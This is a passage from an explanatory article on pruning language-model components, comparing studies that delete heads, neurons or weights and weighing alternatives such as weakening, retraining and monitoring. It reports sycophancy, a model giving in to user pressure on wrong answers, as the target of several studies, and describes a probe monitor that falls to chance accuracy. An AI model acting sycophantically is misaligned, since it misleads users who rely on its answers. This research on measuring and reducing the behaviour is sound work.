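where each p and q is a vector and the strengths s run from largest to smallest. Rank reduction keeps the first r patterns and discards the rest. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, keeping 100 patterns leaves about 200,000 numbers to store instead of a million. The 2023 method LASER raised some models' accuracy by doing this in selected layers. The choice of layers matters. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a separate rank for each layer, with the deepest cuts in the middle of the network, because an equal cut everywhere can degrade performance unnecessarily.

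Recent studies differ in how thoroughly they looked for harm from deletion. Ali, Katz and colleagues deleted neurons to raise accuracy (*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2025). Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro deleted heads to stop models from reciting their training text (*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, 2026). Shapira, Cheng and Orgad deleted single weights, which are much smaller than heads or neurons, to make models less sycophantic (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026).

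| Study | Deleted | Gain | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to three heads | 1.3 to 13.1 points of accuracy | Measured only the task used to choose the heads |
| Ali and colleagues | Influential neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions rose from 75.2% to 82.4% | Chose neurons separately for each task |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads | Recited passages fell from 5,590 to 315 | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16 |
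| Shapira and colleagues | 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B | Answers changed under user pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5% | General test scores changed little, but the model responded less to reliable corrections |

Ali and colleagues deleted the neurons with the most influence on the model's top answer, whereas most pruning methods delete the parts that matter least. They argue that some of these influential neurons produce confident answers through shortcuts that work only on particular datasets. Using ten examples per task, they tried deleting different shares of the most influential neurons in each layer and kept the best setting. Random deletion left accuracy at 75.2%, so the choice of neurons mattered. But a model used for several tasks would need a different deletion for each, and a gain on reading questions could come with a loss on something else.

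Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 16 tokens, wrote the next 16 exactly. Deleting 729 random heads cut the count further, to 140, but raised perplexity to 147. A model that can barely predict text can't recite it either, so a fall in bad behaviour means little unless useful behaviour survives. (The paper prints the same counts for 558 random heads as for 729, so one set is probably a mistake.)

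They chose the heads on one part of a Wikipedia dataset and measured perplexity on another. When they instead used a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the method kept 642 heads rather than 471, so some heads that seem unnecessary for predicting Wikipedia articles may be useful elsewhere. They also caution that longer prompts or other ways of generating text might still recover the memorised passages.

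Shapira and colleagues searched harder for side effects. They estimated how deleting each weight w would change a model's loss on 512 sycophantic answers, using the approximation

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast the loss ℓ changes as w increases. A large positive value means that deleting the weight should make those answers less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same matrices had no effect on sycophancy.

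On 12 general tests, Llama's largest loss after the deletion was 3.2 points, on science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's largest loss was 3.7 points, on a programming test, and it gained on several others. The clearest harm appeared in a test designed to detect it. The team gave the models questions they had answered wrongly, along with a statement attributing the right answer to a reliable source, such as a textbook. This typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 in the original Llama, but by about 17 after the deletion.

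Sycophancy and updating from reliable sources partly depend on the same weights. When the team chose 1,000 Llama weights to reduce updating from reliable sources, 39% were the same as those chosen for sycophancy, compared with 1% for weights chosen to reduce factual recall. A developer who had run only the general tests would have missed the main side effect, so tests should also cover abilities that might depend on the same component.

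Summary figures can hide damage too. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), a model that had lost 30% of its neurons looked fairly normal by a measure of how widely its heads spread their attention, but heads that should have copied the right name were attending strongly to the wrong one. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* reports a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions from deleting a few heads. A deletion that corrected 400 predictions and introduced 129 new errors would give the same figure. Developers need to know both the number of corrections and the number of new errors, especially if the new errors are more serious than the old ones.

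### Alternatives to deletion

Deletion is one of at least five choices.

| Choice | Evidence that favours it |
|---|---|
| Delete | The gain holds on fresh data, and tests of all important uses find no loss that outweighs it |
| Weaken | The score is highest at some strength between zero and normal |
| Act only in some contexts | The component harms one kind of prompt and helps another, and a detector can tell them apart |
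| Retrain | The component has useful and harmful functions, and the developer has good examples to train on |
| Leave in place and monitor | The gain is small or uncertain, or the component helps overall, and a monitor can catch the harm |

The toy model that Nguyen and colleagues analysed illustrates the case for weakening. Its two tasks share a weight w, which should be 0 for task A and k for task B, and training on both equally settles on k/2. If task A makes up a share p of later use, the average error from this weight is

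pw² + (1 − p)(w − k)²

This error is smallest when w = (1 − p)k. If one head supplies all the weight, the best setting is 2(1 − p) times its normal strength, so deleting it is best only if task B never comes up. When task A makes up three-quarters of use, deleting the head and leaving it alone both give an error of k²/4, while running it at half strength gives 3k²/16.

Switching a component off only in some contexts suits cases such as the sycophancy neurons that Liu and colleagues studied. These neurons made a model give in to wrong challenges but also helped it correct false claims. A program could switch them off only when a user disputes an answer, but it would have to detect such prompts reliably, and some users who dispute an answer are right.

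Limiting where an intervention acts can help as well. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) adjusted neurons in a 36-layer model that had an accuracy of 31.56% beforehand. Adjusting all the layers lowered accuracy to 29.41%, while adjusting only the 21 layers that had helped on validation data when adjusted alone raised it to 32.92%.

Reversible methods don't necessarily do less harm than deletion while they are on. Shapira and colleagues tried a system prompt that warned Llama against being overly agreeable. It reduced changed answers from 57.4% to 21.8%, a larger drop than deletion achieved, but accuracy on a test of academic subjects fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. Adding a steering direction to the residual stream barely reduced sycophancy, and accuracy on factual questions fell from 62.4% to 21.6%.

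Retraining can improve a model much more than deletion when a developer has enough examples. Ali and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 78.1% by deleting neurons, while training the whole model on all the labelled examples raised it to 88.8%. Retraining doesn't always need so much data, as Yin and colleagues found with 700 safety examples. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method between the two, which finds the neurons that best predict sycophantic answers and trains only those. If a developer plans to train the model further anyway, the effect of a deletion may not last, because models can relearn the behaviour it removed.

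Monitoring leaves the component's useful functions intact, but the monitor has to work on prompts unlike those used to build it. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers, and it was right 99.4% of the time on new questions with familiar wording. When users pushed back after the model had answered, the probe's accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. It still tended to give sycophantic answers higher scores than other answers, so the main fault was the cut-off score. A developer would need to reset the cut-off for each kind of conversation and decide what to do when the monitor raises an alarm.

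### A worked decision

Suppose deleting a head raises accuracy by 3 points on a task that makes up 5% of a model's use, and lowers it by 0.3 points on the other 95%. The weighted change is

0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.150 − 0.285 = −0.135 points

In 100,000 uses, the model would give 150 more correct answers on the task and 285 fewer elsewhere, a net loss of 135 with this mix of uses. The deletion would break even if the task made up about 9.1% of use, so it could help a company whose customers mostly need that task.

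The weights can reflect harm as well as frequency. If a mistake on the task did twice as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, the result would be 0.300 − 0.285 = +0.015, slightly in favour of deletion. The disagreement over Macquarie Island was partly about how to weigh different effects, since Dowding and colleagues complained that the original study had ignored the benefits to seabirds.

The small loss on other tasks is the hardest quantity to measure. If the task that improves makes up 5% of use, the deletion is worthwhile only if the loss elsewhere is below 0.16 points. The standard error of 0.5 points in the earlier example, which used 2,000 questions, is far too large to detect such a loss. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 50,000 questions. A report that general performance "did not change significantly" on a few thousand questions is therefore weak support for a permanent deletion.

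The developer can compare the alternatives the same way. The half-strength figures below are invented. The detector is assumed to catch 90% of the task's prompts and wrongly flag 5% of all others.

| Choice | Change on the task | Change elsewhere | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | +3.0 | −0.3 | −0.135 |
| Run at half strength | +2.0 | −0.1 | +0.005 |
| Switch off when the detector flags a prompt | +2.7 | −0.015 | +0.121 |

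The detector gives the best result because it avoids most of the loss on other prompts. The calculation assumes that wrongly flagged prompts lose 0.3 points on average, like the rest. But these wrongly flagged prompts probably resemble the task more than the rest do, so the developer should measure the effect on them separately before relying on the detector.
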